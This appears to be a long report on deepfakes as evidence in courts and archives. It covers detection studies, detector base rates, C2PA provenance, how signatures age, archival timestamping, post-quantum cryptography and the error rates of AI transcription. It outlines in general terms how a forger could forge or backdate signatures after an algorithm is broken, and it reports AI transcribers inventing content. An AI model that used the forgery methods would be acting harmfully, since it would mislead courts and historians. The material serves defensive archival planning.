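Claims of fakery have been less successful in court. In March 2022 a jury in Washington convicted Guy Reffitt, the first person to stand trial over the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. His lawyer had suggested that the evidence against him might include deepfakes, but Reffitt's son testified for the prosecution. A voter who sees only a clip and a denial has no such witness. Still, the verdict does not show whether any juror took the suggestion seriously before rejecting it.

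The two decisions that Furman cites on baseless claims differ in when the judge stepped in. In *United States v. Peterson*, the jury never saw the demonstration of faked text messages. In *Lee v. City of Troy*, the jury heard the baseless claim and found for the side that made it. The judge could only undo the result afterwards, when the plaintiff had already been denied a fair hearing.

The committee concedes in its note to draft Rule 901(c) that the rule would not directly address jurors who conclude that no evidence can be trusted. The experiments on politicians cannot show how common such jurors are, because their participants did not hear cross-examination, receive a judge's instructions or have to persuade eleven other people. The mock jurors who watched the trial about the Yemen airstrike were closer to real jurors, and they generally accepted the video, but an expert had explained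 it to them.

The effect on historians is even harder to study, because nobody can test how historians in 2070 will judge today's denials. They will have some advantages over voters, since they will probably have no stake in the politician's career and can discount a denial from someone who had a strong reason to lie. But many newspapers report a famous person's denial, while the evidence that refuted it may exist only in a forensic report or a reporter's notes. If those are lost, a historian could have the recording and the denial but no way to tell which to believe.

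## Whether people or software can tell synthetic from genuine

A historian who has only a recording and a denial could still settle the matter if she could tell a fake by listening. The competing views depend on this ability to different degrees. Lawyers who would keep the existing rules rely on it most, because under Rule 901 a disputed recording goes to the jury on the assumption that jurors can judge it. Draft Rule 901(c) gives more of the decision to the judge, which helps only if judges are better than jurors at spotting fakes or hear better evidence. Archivists, developers of signing standards and investigators who corroborate recordings look for evidence outside the content, so they lose little if nobody can spot a fake. The pessimists' case would then get stronger, because a false denial would be harder to refute.

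Some judges already think people can no longer tell synthetic evidence from genuine. Gizmodo quotes Judge Gates, who chairs an Arizona court group on AI evidence, as saying that the "ability to determine based on looking at it is gone." This would affect many trials. Researchers led by the University of Colorado Boulder found that more than 80% of cases involve some form of video, while judges and jurors get little training in assessing altered clips, according to Digital Watch's *Report calls for new regulations as AI deepfakes threaten legal evidence*.

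### A test of 1,783 people

Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University tested the assumption behind Rule 901 in *The Authentication Illusion*, forthcoming in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. The abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), reports that 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, classified 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, they did slightly worse than chance, by a statistically significant margin.

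| Medium | Accuracy | Direction of error | Whom the error would help in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | At chance | Accepting synthetic items as genuine | A forger |
| Audio | At chance | Accepting synthetic items as genuine | A forger |
| Video | Below chance | Dismissing genuine items as fabricated | Someone who falsely denies a real recording |
| Text | Below chance | Dismissing genuine items as fabricated | Someone who falsely denies a real document |

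People can favor one answer and still score exactly at chance. Suppose half of a set of audio clips are genuine, and listeners call 70% of the genuine clips and 70% of the fakes genuine. They will correctly identify 70% of the genuine clips and 30% of the fakes, which averages 50%. When such a listener says a voicemail is genuine, her opinion is no evidence that it is, because she would have been just as likely to say the same about a fake.

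Legal training gave no advantage. This matters for an earlier proposal by Rebecca Delfino, a law professor who wanted judges instead of juries to decide authenticity. She argued that studies were beginning to show that jurors can't really detect deepfakes, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, and she says the federal committee dismissed her idea "out of hand." If judges are no better than jurors at spotting fakes by eye, giving them the decision won't make detection by eye more accurate. It could still help because a judge can hold a separate hearing, read expert reports and give reasons that an appeals court can check, none of which a jury does.

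Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy, and they were most confident about the medium they judged worst. Doing the task made them less confident, but the size of the drop had little to do with how well each person had done. Warning jurors that fakes are hard to spot might therefore make them more hesitant without making them more accurate. *Deepfakes in Court* (2025) cites an earlier finding of overconfidence, a 2021 paper by Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra subtitled "People Cannot Detect Deepfakes but Think They Can."

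### From single clips to a trial

The study had enough participants to give a precise average for these 28 items, but that average is a much less reliable guide to how people would do on other items. If each medium had seven items, one odd-looking genuine video could noticeably lower the average for video. Suppose people split evenly on the other six videos but 90% called this one a fake. Average accuracy for video would fall from 50% to about 44%, and people would seem to do worse than chance on video.

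The result therefore depends heavily on how the researchers chose the items. A set of the most convincing fakes would be harder than a random sample of AI output, though that may be fair, because a forger trying to win a lawsuit would also pick her best attempt. A set of unusually strange genuine clips would be harder to justify. Different material would be most likely to change the finding that people did worse than chance on video and text, and less likely to change the finding that they were not much better than chance at anything.

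Participants also knew that some items were synthetic, whereas most jurors have no particular reason to suspect this until someone raises it. Jurors would probably wrongly reject fewer genuine videos and accept more fakes.

A stronger defence of Rule 901 is that jurors seldom have to judge a clip without other evidence. In *Amyda*, they heard a woman explain how she recognised her bedroom and a man's tattoo, and the defence could cross-examine her. Wang and colleagues measured only the part of the task that depends on looking and listening. But much of the damage from fakes occurs where there is very little context. A reporter may have only an anonymous clip and two hours to check it. The prosecutors in *Hernandez* had an informant's material and no opponent to question it. Context can also mislead, as it did for people who knew the Maryland principal's voice.

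The results on detecting AI-written text matter little for council minutes, which are authentic if the council approved them, no matter who or what drafted them. These results matter more when authorship is part of the claim, as with a diary or a witness's own statement. A juror who wrongly thinks a program wrote a woman's diary may disregard her best evidence.

Even specialists struggle with unaided judgment. By June 2026 Hany Farid, a leading expert in digital forensics, had begun to fail his own tests, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), which summarises a New York Times profile. "I feel like I'm going blind," he said. He also told a class at Berkeley that he remained confident in his abilities. Both remarks can be true if the tests measure what he can see at a glance, since an investigation can also use measurements and records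 that are not visible to the eye.

### How detection software works

Developers build a detector by training a program to separate thousands of labeled genuine and synthetic files. The program picks up statistical differences that people mostly miss. For example, a camera's sensor leaves a faint grain in every photograph, while an image generator leaves different regularities. Video detectors can also use the way a face changes from frame to frame. Audio detectors look for frequencies that speech software reproduces imperfectly, and text detectors often measure how predictable each word is. The output is usually a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the software flags a file.

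A detector learns from examples, so it works best on output from the generators that produced them. A new generator may leave different traces, and the detector will tend to miss its output until its developers collect samples and retrain it. This can happen even if the people who build generators aren't trying to defeat detectors, because making pictures more realistic removes differences that a detector could have used.

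Detectors also tend to do worse on files that have circulated in the real world than on laboratory test sets. Messaging apps compress videos before sending them, which discards fine detail, and a witness who received a video that way never had a higher-quality copy. Formal writing is also difficult for detectors. Council minutes use set phrases, so minutes a clerk wrote unaided may be nearly as predictable as minutes a program generated.

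*Deepfakes in Court* (2024) describes detection technologies as unreliable and biased, and finds no foolproof way to classify text, audio, video or images. If that bias meant more false alarms for some groups of faces, people in those groups would have to defend genuine recordings in court more often. Both generators and detectors have changed since 2024, so these findings need retesting. A useful test for courts would use new generators and files that have passed through phones and messaging apps.

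Public checking tools mostly look for watermarks, which limits what they can find. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) reports that Google's site, SynthID.com, detects only fakes made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. A general-purpose chatbot is a poor substitute. Gizmodo used Google's AI tools to create a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Google's Gemini then wrongly classified it as a real photo of the two men with Grimace added.

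A watermark check can be technically correct and still mislead people. On November 28, 2026, Congressman Ro Khanna posted a photo of himself watching football with his father. Users ran it through the Google and OpenAI tools, which flagged it, and a note on the post said: "This image is AI-generated, as confirmed by OpenAI's official verification tool." The photo was real, but *Don't Be Like Ro Khanna* (Novak, 2026) reports that Khanna had used AI to blur some family pictures in it. He had unintentionally caused the same confusion that the Microsoft researchers warned an attacker could create on purpose.

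### When most exhibits are genuine

To decide how far to trust a detector's alarm, a judge needs to know both how accurate the detector is and how common fakes are among the items tested, which statisticians call the base rate.

Suppose courts run 10,000 exhibits, 100 of them fake, through a detector that correctly classifies 95% of fakes and 95% of genuine exhibits. It would flag 95 of the fakes, along with 5% of the 9,900 genuine exhibits, or 495. Only about 16% of the 590 flagged exhibits would be fake, so a judge who excluded them all would exclude about five genuine exhibits for each fake.

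The same software looks far better where fakes are common:

| Fakes among 10,000 items | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

The last row may be close to conditions online. Farid estimates that half of widely viewed internet content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. Court exhibits are probably nearer the first row, since most are ordinary documents and recordings that neither side disputes, although nobody knows what share are fake. A company could honestly advertise a detector based on its record with social media posts, but most of the alarms it raised in court could still be false.

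A clean result is more reliable when the base rate of fakes is low, but it adds little information. In the first row, the detector passes 9,410 exhibits, of which five are fake, so a clean result raises the chance that an exhibit is genuine from 99% to 99.95%.

Courts could raise the threshold so that the software flags only exhibits with extreme scores. If it then caught 60 of the 100 fakes and flagged one genuine exhibit in a thousand, about 86% of the exhibits it flagged would be fake, but it would miss the other 40 fakes. Courts could also run every flagged exhibit through a second detector. If that detector were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, about 78% of the exhibits flagged by both would be fake. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, though, because developers train many detectors on similar collections, and two programs may misclassify the same badly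 compressed clip.

It makes more sense to test only exhibits that someone already has a reason to doubt. If outside evidence makes a recording 50% likely to be fake, an alarm from this detector raises the probability to 95%. That supports one feature of the reform Wang and colleagues propose, which would make technical screening routine only after an opponent gives a specific reason for suspicion and would not let any single tool decide the matter.

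### What OpenAI and Meta told the rules committee

The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules opened its meeting on October 15, 2026 with a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said AI images keep improving and that she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting them in the future, according to Brinsa. She added that watermarking methods differ from company to company, which means no single check works on everything. She expects the methods to get better but not to become fully dependable. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said people cannot distinguish recent models' output from authentic material, and that this output now takes little money or time to make.

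Both have worked on the C2PA standard or on watermarks. Brinsa takes their pessimism about detection as an honest assessment by people well placed to know. Their work may also give them a reason to prefer labels to detectors, but Anderson's testimony is more credible because she conceded that labels have limits too.

Norder's claim deserves more confidence than Anderson's. It concerns what people can do now, and the Florida State results broadly support it, whereas Anderson's is a prediction about all future methods. Detectors may well keep getting less accurate on new images for the reasons already given, but they can be useful without working on every image, and her remark about images doesn't cover the other records that surround a file. The panel also included Farid, the Northwestern computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian, an official from the US standards agency NIST, a forensic expert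 witness and a specialist from the federal defenders' system.

### An acquittal in New Hampshire

In a prosecution for making a deepfake, the state must prove that the content is fake, whereas most arguments about deepfakes in court concern a party who must show that a recording is genuine. In September 2026 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Jaxen Cole, a social media personality, on two felony counts of fraudulent use of deepfakes (Martin, *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*). It was the state's first deepfake prosecution. Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, connects the verdict with the difficulty of proving that content is AI-generated when it looks almost exactly like the real thing.

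Juries don't give reasons, so the acquittal is weak evidence about any particular method of proof. But it is generally hard to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that material is fake. Even if a prosecutor started from an even chance and the 95% detector flagged the material, there would still be a one in twenty chance that it was genuine, and many jurors would call that a reasonable doubt. When nobody can tell, the side with the burden of proof loses. The same uncertainty can lead a jury to acquit a person accused of making a fake and a strict court to exclude an honest person's genuine recording. It also weakens one federal committee member's argument against Rule 901(c), that the criminal law already deters people from offering deepfakes.

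### What a forensic examiner can still establish

An examiner who has the phone that supposedly made a recording can check much more than a detector can from a copy. She first makes an exact copy of the phone's storage and computes its hash, so that the other side can check her work. She then checks whether the video is in the folder where the camera app saves its files, and whether its number falls between those of videos taken before and after it. The phone's logs may show that the camera was running at the stated time. The phone may also have made a thumbnail of the video, or sent a backup to a cloud company that evening. Tiny manufacturing differences in camera sensors leave a faint pattern in pictures, so she can take test shots with the same phone and compare their pattern with the video's.

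A capable forger might imitate one of these signs, but imitating all of them is much harder, and some are stored by a cloud company or phone network that the forger doesn't control. Checking these signs is another form of corroboration, with the device and its suppliers as the other sources.

If the phone is gone, the examiner can still check whether the file's structure and compression match the phone model that supposedly made it. A copy that has passed through a messaging app may have lost these details. Delfino (2025) warns that metadata checks may miss AI manipulation, so clean metadata is not enough by itself to show that a file is genuine.

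The federal committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has taken a similar approach. In a memo of September 15, 2026, he proposed adding to the note on Rule 901(c) a list of facts that could support a claim of fabrication. The list includes inconsistent timestamps, gaps in custody, the absence of the original file, the proponent's known use of generative AI, and independent evidence that contradicts the item. Brinsa counts eight entries, and at most two describe anything a person could see or hear in the item itself.

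Such a list would be useful to the manager in the voicemail example, but judges would need to apply it carefully. A missing original may mean that someone forged the recording, or just that the recipient bought a new phone, as the warehouse worker did. An examiner might still find the message in a cloud backup from the week it arrived, which would be much better evidence than her recognition of the voice.

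All this takes time and money. The owner has to hand over a phone that may contain her medical history and private messages. The expert has to write a report and defend it, and the other side may need its own expert. According to PYMNTS, Farid told his students that half of an average social media post's life is over in under 90 seconds, and that "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over." Newsrooms usually can't wait months for an examination the way a court can.

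Historians can wait longest to judge a disputed file. By 2070, the phone it came from will probably be dead and the network's logs deleted, but the generators of 2026 will be well studied, and a detector trained on their output may find traces that nobody can recognise now. Laser-printed letterheads similarly exposed the forged wartime files in the UK National Archives. This will only work if somebody keeps samples of the generators' output and the disputed file in its original form, not only a compressed copy.

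## Whether provenance data will last for decades

A historian in 2070 could more easily judge a disputed file if it still carried the signed proof of origin that its camera or software had attached. The proof will help only if it survives the file's upload to social media and someone can still check the signature.

### What platforms keep

Washington Post reporters made a clip with OpenAI's Sora video generator, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube indicated that the clip was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

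Indicator, a site that reports on digital deception, ran larger tests in October 2025 and March 2026. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made files with ten AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in September 2026. Each test checked whether the platform would label the content as AI-generated without prompting.

| Test | Platforms | Material | Labelled |
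|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, 2025 | 8 | One video, posted on each | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 5 | 516 posts | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | 5 | More than 200 images and videos | From 14% of images on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 4 | 17 files, 59 uploads | 36 (61%) |

The tests used different tools and platforms, so the rise is only rough evidence of progress. Instagram is the closest comparison. In March it labelled 15 of 105 images made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September it labelled all five files from those companies, but five is a small sample.

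Some failures happen because companies use different fields for the same information. IPTC explains that Meta's AI tool marks its images in a standard photo metadata field, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently did not check. TikTok also missed both OpenAI files in the September test, which is harder to excuse because TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata and OpenAI's files carry it.

Whether the platform keeps the provenance data matters more to later readers than whether it shows a label, because the label is part of the platform's page and will probably disappear with it. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, most of the original provenance signals were gone, even where the platform had evidently read them. The exceptions were the signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools look for. TikTok consistently attached its own C2PA data to the posts it had labelled.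 A saved copy of one of those videos therefore includes TikTok's record that it was made with AI, but may no longer include the generator's original data.

All these audits tested AI-generated files and not signed photographs from cameras, which would go through much the same processing. Such photographs are also still rare. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports on a crawl, mostly of news sites, that had analysed 6,845 images by July 2026. Only 15 had C2PA data, and a camera maker had signed none of them. One of the 15 no longer matched its hash, and another had an expired certificate.

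### Reconnecting a file with its history

If a picture has lost its manifest, the signed provenance data, software can use an identifier in an invisible watermark to find a copy in an online repository. C2PA suggests also storing a fingerprint of the picture in the manifest, so that the software can check that the watermark wasn't copied from another picture.

A perceptual hash changes little when the file changes a little, unlike a cryptographic hash. One common method shrinks the picture to a small grid and records whether each square is brighter than the next, which gives 64 yes-or-no answers. A resized copy gives nearly the same answers, while two unrelated pictures differ on about 32 of them.

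A fingerprint can also find a manifest when a picture has no watermark, but this becomes less reliable as the repository grows. Suppose a search accepts any picture whose fingerprint differs in ten or fewer answers. If the answers were independent, an unrelated picture would match about once in 100 million comparisons, so a search of ten billion pictures would return about 100 wrong matches. C2PA therefore recommends that a person compare the pictures by eye.

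Finding a manifest by fingerprint could be useful years later, as one of C2PA's examples shows. Someone takes an old video of civil unrest, gives it a new manifest and presents it as recent. A news producer searches by the video's fingerprint and finds the original manifest, whose timestamp is several years older.

Watermarks survive ordinary handling much better than metadata. In the September test, the marks that Google's and OpenAI's tools detect survived the platforms' compression and resizing, although at most five of the 17 files had SynthID. Watermarks have also survived harsher laboratory tests. In *The Stable Signature* (2023), Fernandez and colleagues cropped watermarked AI images to a tenth of their content and still identified more than 90% of them, with fewer than one false alarm per million. In *StegaStamp* (2020), Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng photographed printed and displayed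 pictures and recovered a 56-bit code, which is long enough for an identifier but far too short for a manifest. Each result applies to one watermarking method and is weak evidence about others.

A watermark can also remain in a file after the tools for reading it are gone. Only Google's detector can reliably find a SynthID mark, and an identifier is useless once the repository it points to has closed. An archive that wants to have the manifest in 2056 should store it with the picture now.

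### How a signature ages

A signature can stop working as evidence if its certificate expires, the organisation that issued the certificate disappears, someone breaks the algorithm, or an archive converts the file.

Certificate expiry is the earliest problem for provenance data. Under C2PA's May 2025 technical specification, *Content Credentials*, software checks whether the certificate was valid at the time given in a trusted timestamp. If the file has no such timestamp, the software uses the date of the check, so the signature fails once the certificate expires. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's secretary of state that passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that American law requires officials to keep federal election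 records for 22 months.

If a camera was offline when it took a picture, other software can add a timestamp afterwards, but only while the camera's certificate is still valid. This is a serious problem for archives, which often receive files ten or more years after they were created. By then, an archivist can record that the signature was intact when the file arrived, but can't restore its validity under C2PA's rules.

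When a certificate authority disappears, the effect is less abrupt. Checking software may need to ask the authority whether it has revoked a certificate, and a server running in 2026 is unlikely to respond in 2056. The specification lets signers store the response in the file. If no response was stored and the server is gone, the software reports that it could not check, but it does not reject the signature. A historian would then be unable to tell whether the manufacturer had withdrawn the certificate, as Nikon did with one of its cameras. The historian would also need the trust list that was in force in 2026 and software that can read it.

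The consequences are worst when someone breaks the signature algorithm. A signature is convincing because nobody can practically work out the private key from the public one. If that changes, a forger can work out a 2026 camera's private key and sign a new picture with it. C2PA accepts a timestamp even after the timestamp authority's certificate has expired, so a forger who recovered that authority's key could also backdate the picture.

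C2PA can respond by removing the algorithm from its lists of allowed and deprecated algorithms, after which software rejects every signature that uses it. This would stop the forgeries, but genuine photographs from 2026 would also fail validation. According to the specification, a photograph's manifest "would remain valid indefinitely," but under the specification's own rules this is true only if the photograph has a trusted timestamp and C2PA keeps the algorithms on its lists.

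Converting a file to a new format changes its hash, so the original signature no longer matches the file that people open. An archive can plan for this and the other three problems if it starts early enough.

### A photograph signed in 2026 and examined in 2056

Take the photograph of the planning committee's chair shaking hands with a developer. With invented dates, its history might run as follows:

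| Year | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | The camera signs the photograph | The newspaper obtains a trusted timestamp that evening |
| 2031 | The newspaper gives the file to an archive | The archive timestamps the photograph and its supporting evidence, using a newer signature algorithm |
| 2040 | Experts warn that the newer algorithm is weakening | The archive timestamps the 2031 timestamp, using a third algorithm |
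| 2047 | Experts warn that the hash function is weakening | The archive hashes the files again with a new function and timestamps the result |
| 2050 | Software stops opening the old picture format | The archive converts the photograph and signs a statement linking the two files |

An internet standard from 2007, RFC 4998, defines a format called an evidence record for storing such a series of timestamps. An archive can cover a whole collection with one timestamp. It hashes every file, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, then gets that hash timestamped. To prove that one photograph was among a million files, the archive needs only about 20 of the intermediate hashes, which together take up less than a kilobyte.

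In 2031 the archive should include the manifest, the certificates, the revocation answer, the trust list and the newspaper's timestamp. The timestamp needs this protection because, as Golaszewski and colleagues found, C2PA's signed data doesn't refer to it, so someone could replace it without invalidating the signature.

The renewal in 2040 takes little work because only the signature on the last timestamp is at risk. The archive hashes that timestamp and has an authority sign the result with a stronger algorithm, without opening the photograph. The renewal in 2047 takes far more work because a weak hash function threatens the link between the evidence and the files. The archive has to read every file again, hash it with the new function together with its earlier timestamps, and obtain a new timestamp for the result. For a large video collection, that could take months.

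The statement from 2050 contains the archive's usual conversion notes and the hashes of both files. The archive signs and timestamps the statement, then renews it with everything else. The archive also keeps the original picture.

In 2056 the historian works backwards. She first checks the archive's statement, which links the converted picture to the original. The 2047 timestamp shows that the original and its earlier evidence existed in 2047, before anyone could exploit the old hash function. The 2040 timestamp shows that the 2031 timestamp existed while its algorithm was still sound. The 2031 timestamp does the same for the camera's signature and the newspaper's timestamp. She can conclude that somebody signed this picture with that camera's key by the stated evening in 2026, but she still has to find out what the handshake meant.

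Now suppose that forging the camera's type of signature becomes possible in 2035, and that the archive, short of staff, obtains its first timestamp in 2038 instead of 2031. The photograph is unchanged and its signature still passes the mathematical check, but for three years anyone could have produced a picture with an equally valid signature and a timestamp dated 2026. The archive's evidence record now proves only that the file existed in 2038, and no later renewal can recover proof for the preceding 12 years. Because one timestamp may cover a million files, one missed deadline can cause the same loss for all of them.

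The historian would have to rely on other evidence, such as the archive's accession entry from 2031 or a printed copy of the newspaper. That might well be enough, but she would then be trusting the archive or the newspaper, and signatures were supposed to reduce the need for that trust. Someone who keeps a signed video on an old phone is in a weaker position, because no institution will renew anything for them.

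### What the cryptanalysis of 2026 changes

Most signatures today use RSA or elliptic-curve algorithms, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. The main planned replacement is ML-DSA, a US standard. Its security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In 2026, AI models found weaknesses in related systems.

In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant signatures. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, so a key meant to withstand 2¹²⁸ steps of work would withstand only about 2⁶⁴, which is within reach of a well-funded attacker. The model needed 60 hours to find a weakness that experts had missed in two years of review. HAWK's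 designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no archive lost anything, but an archive that had adopted it early would have had to renew its evidence immediately.

On November 30, Anthropic published four more papers of results from an internal Claude model. The main result was a faster quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the algorithm does not break ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. The US standards agency NIST said on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

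Another warning that week may matter more for existing records. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that US officials were urging a faster switch because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat." Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's. Without the details, an archivist can't know which signatures are in danger or how soon.

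This uncertainty is easier to manage for signatures than for secrets. A spy can copy an encrypted file now and read it once someone breaks the encryption, and the owner cannot prevent this later. An old signature remains credible after its algorithm is broken if independent evidence shows that the signature predates the break. But an archive can act in time only if it hears about the break, and whoever finds one may keep it secret. An archive is therefore safer if it renews its timestamps well before experts agree that an algorithm is failing, and if it obtains two timestamps that rely on different kinds of mathematics. SLH-DSA, another US standard, depends on hash functions instead of lattices, so a better attack on lattices would not weaken it.

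Document software is further ahead than photo software in adopting post-quantum signatures. According to the PDF Association, the companies BFO and Adobe exchanged a PDF signed with ML-DSA in May 2025 and others signed with SLH-DSA soon afterwards. PDF companies then agreed to add both algorithms to the format's specification. A council may therefore be able to put a post-quantum signature on its approved minutes before a newspaper can put one on a photograph.

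C2PA says it will support post-quantum signatures in future. It can now build on a published standard for using ML-DSA in COSE, the signature format that Content Credentials use. Musings on Digital Identity (2026), a blog about identity standards, places that standard in the second of four steps: developing the algorithms, writing standards for using them, updating software and deploying it. Camera makers may take longest to deploy it, because a camera sold today could still be signing pictures with its original algorithm in 2036. In the meantime, archives can protect an elliptic-curve signature by adding a post-quantum timestamp as soon as they receive the file.

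### Blockchains and ordinary logs

An archive can also prove that a file existed by a certain date by putting its hash somewhere that nobody can secretly change. In 1995 the timestamping company Surety began printing a hash covering all the documents its customers had registered in the *New York Times* every week. Anyone can check that hash against a library's copy of the newspaper, and no future attack on signatures will alter the printed hash.

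Evidence of this kind still depends on the hash function, but hash functions tend to fail gradually. In 2004, researchers showed how to create two files with the same MD5 hash. Twenty years later, there was still no practical way to create a file that matched the MD5 hash of an existing one, which someone would need to do to replace an archived photograph undetected.

A blockchain applies the same idea with computers. Each block of entries includes a hash of the previous block, and many participants hold copies, so a change to an old entry would be obvious. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026) proposes using a blockchain that a consortium would run to authenticate photographs. C2PA does not rely on blockchains, citing their complexity, energy use and difficulty in handling large volumes, though some of its members have used them to store Content Credentials.

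The best archival evidence comes from the ARCHANGEL project, which ran a trial with the national archives of the United Kingdom, Estonia and Norway. The project used a neural network to compute video fingerprints that still match after a change of format, which would defeat an ordinary hash. An archive can recompute such a fingerprint only with the same trained network, so the project had to protect the network too. The trial showed that several archives could run the system together, but the project ended in 2019, so it could not show that they would keep running it for 30 years.

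Another design would remove the need for repeated timestamps. In a 2020 article in the *Records Management Journal*, Bralić, Stančić and Stengård proposed that several institutions check a signature while its certificate is still valid and record the result on a shared blockchain. A reader in 2056 would consult that result instead of testing the old signature. The design is practical, but the reader would have to trust the institutions that checked the signature, and their blockchain would have to survive.

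An institution can get many of the same benefits from a plain log to which it only adds entries. The main danger is that the institution could show one version of the log to a court and another to a historian. To prevent this, outside witnesses regularly sign a summary of the log, so everyone can check that they have the same version. Like any digital signatures, these become less secure over time. TrustFabric, a Google team that builds such logs, thinks quantum computers will probably be able to forge both the logs' and the witnesses' elliptic-curve signatures, and is adding support for ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum attacks.

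For a small group of archives that already know each other, a blockchain adds little to an exchange of hash lists, and it requires specialised software that somebody has to maintain. A public blockchain could help a person or organisation with no such partners, although nobody can promise that any particular blockchain will exist in 2056. Archives have not settled on a method. Encoding the Past's *Preserving Trust in AI Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026) mentions a working group of the Trust in Archives Initiative that is helping archives of all sizes compare the options. Even a town archive could combine the hashes of its whole collection into one 64-character string each year, print it in the council's annual report and send copies to a few distant libraries. If the archive later missed a renewal, the printed reports could still show which files it had held, and by what year.

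## Whether records written by AI are accurate enough to rely on

A well-kept series of timestamps can prove in 2056 that nobody has changed a set of minutes since 2026, but it can't show whether the software recorded the vote correctly. How far anyone can rely on the minutes depends on how often such software makes mistakes and on whether the people who approve its drafts notice them.

### What an AI-written record can prove

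Suppose software listens to a medical appointment and drafts a note saying that the patient has stopped taking her tablets, and the doctor signs it. The software's logs can show fairly directly that it produced those words, and the signature shows that the doctor approved them. The note is much less direct evidence that the patient stopped taking the tablets, because that inference relies on the microphone having picked up her voice, the software having transcribed it correctly and kept her meaning when it shortened the conversation, and the patient having told the truth.

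A signature is the best evidence that a record is accurate when the signer was in the room and still remembers what happened. A doctor who reads the note that evening may notice that it names the wrong drug, but a supervisor who wasn't there can catch only errors that look implausible.

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, distinguishes transcribing speech, which should be faithful to what people said, from summarizing it in a note, which takes judgment about what to leave out. Omitting a sentence is always an error in a transcript but may be a sensible choice in a summary, so error rates for summaries are harder to define. *Beyond human ears*, a paper on the risks of AI scribes in medicine, notes that some studies count only false facts as inventions while others also count inconsistencies and omissions, so their results (often around 1% to 3%)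 are hard to compare.

### Transcripts

Engineers usually measure transcription accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of words the software substituted, dropped or added, divided by the number people said. Suppose a suspect says "I didn't hit her" in an interview of 1,000 words, and the software writes "I did hit her" but gets every other word right. The transcript then contains a false confession, although its error rate is only 0.1%.

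Transcription software can also add sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the clips they transcribed with OpenAI's Whisper. They classed 38% of these inventions as harmful, for example because they added violence. Long pauses made inventions more likely, so they were more common in transcripts of people with aphasia, a disorder that affects speech. These results describe software from 2023 and are no guide to current products, but they will still matter to a historian who finds a Whisper transcript from that year without its audio.

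AI systems still perform poorly on difficult audio. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), which evaluates AI systems that analyse police footage, reports scores of 37.8 to 49.7 out of 100 for identifying events in audio with shouting or crowds. The measure penalises both missed events and false ones. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) found that noise and interruptions made transcripts of body-camera footage less accurate, and that overlapping speech made it hard to tell who was talking. Recordings of arrests and protests often have these problems, so average accuracy on recordings from quiet offices would overstate how well the software does on the recordings people are most likely to dispute.

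Using a language model to tidy up a transcript can make it less accurate. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) cites research in which a model not specially trained for the task introduced more errors than it fixed. The edited transcript may also read more smoothly, which makes its errors harder to spot.

Hertfordshire Constabulary in England tried an AI tool that transcribed calls and drafted reports from them, but has since stopped using it. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) discusses the case and suggests that officers would be unlikely to correct such transcripts, because nobody remembers a whole conversation and checking the audio takes a long time.

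### Clinical notes

Medicine has some of the best measurements, because hospitals adopted AI scribes early and clinicians can check the notes. The largest manual evaluation so far, by Asgari and colleagues, covered 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they found invented content at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at a rate of 3.45%. They judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or care.

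A rate of 1.47% per sentence implies a much higher rate per note. If notes have 30 sentences each and errors fall at random, about 36% of notes would contain at least one invention, and about 18% a serious one. Errors probably cluster in harder consultations, which would lower both figures.

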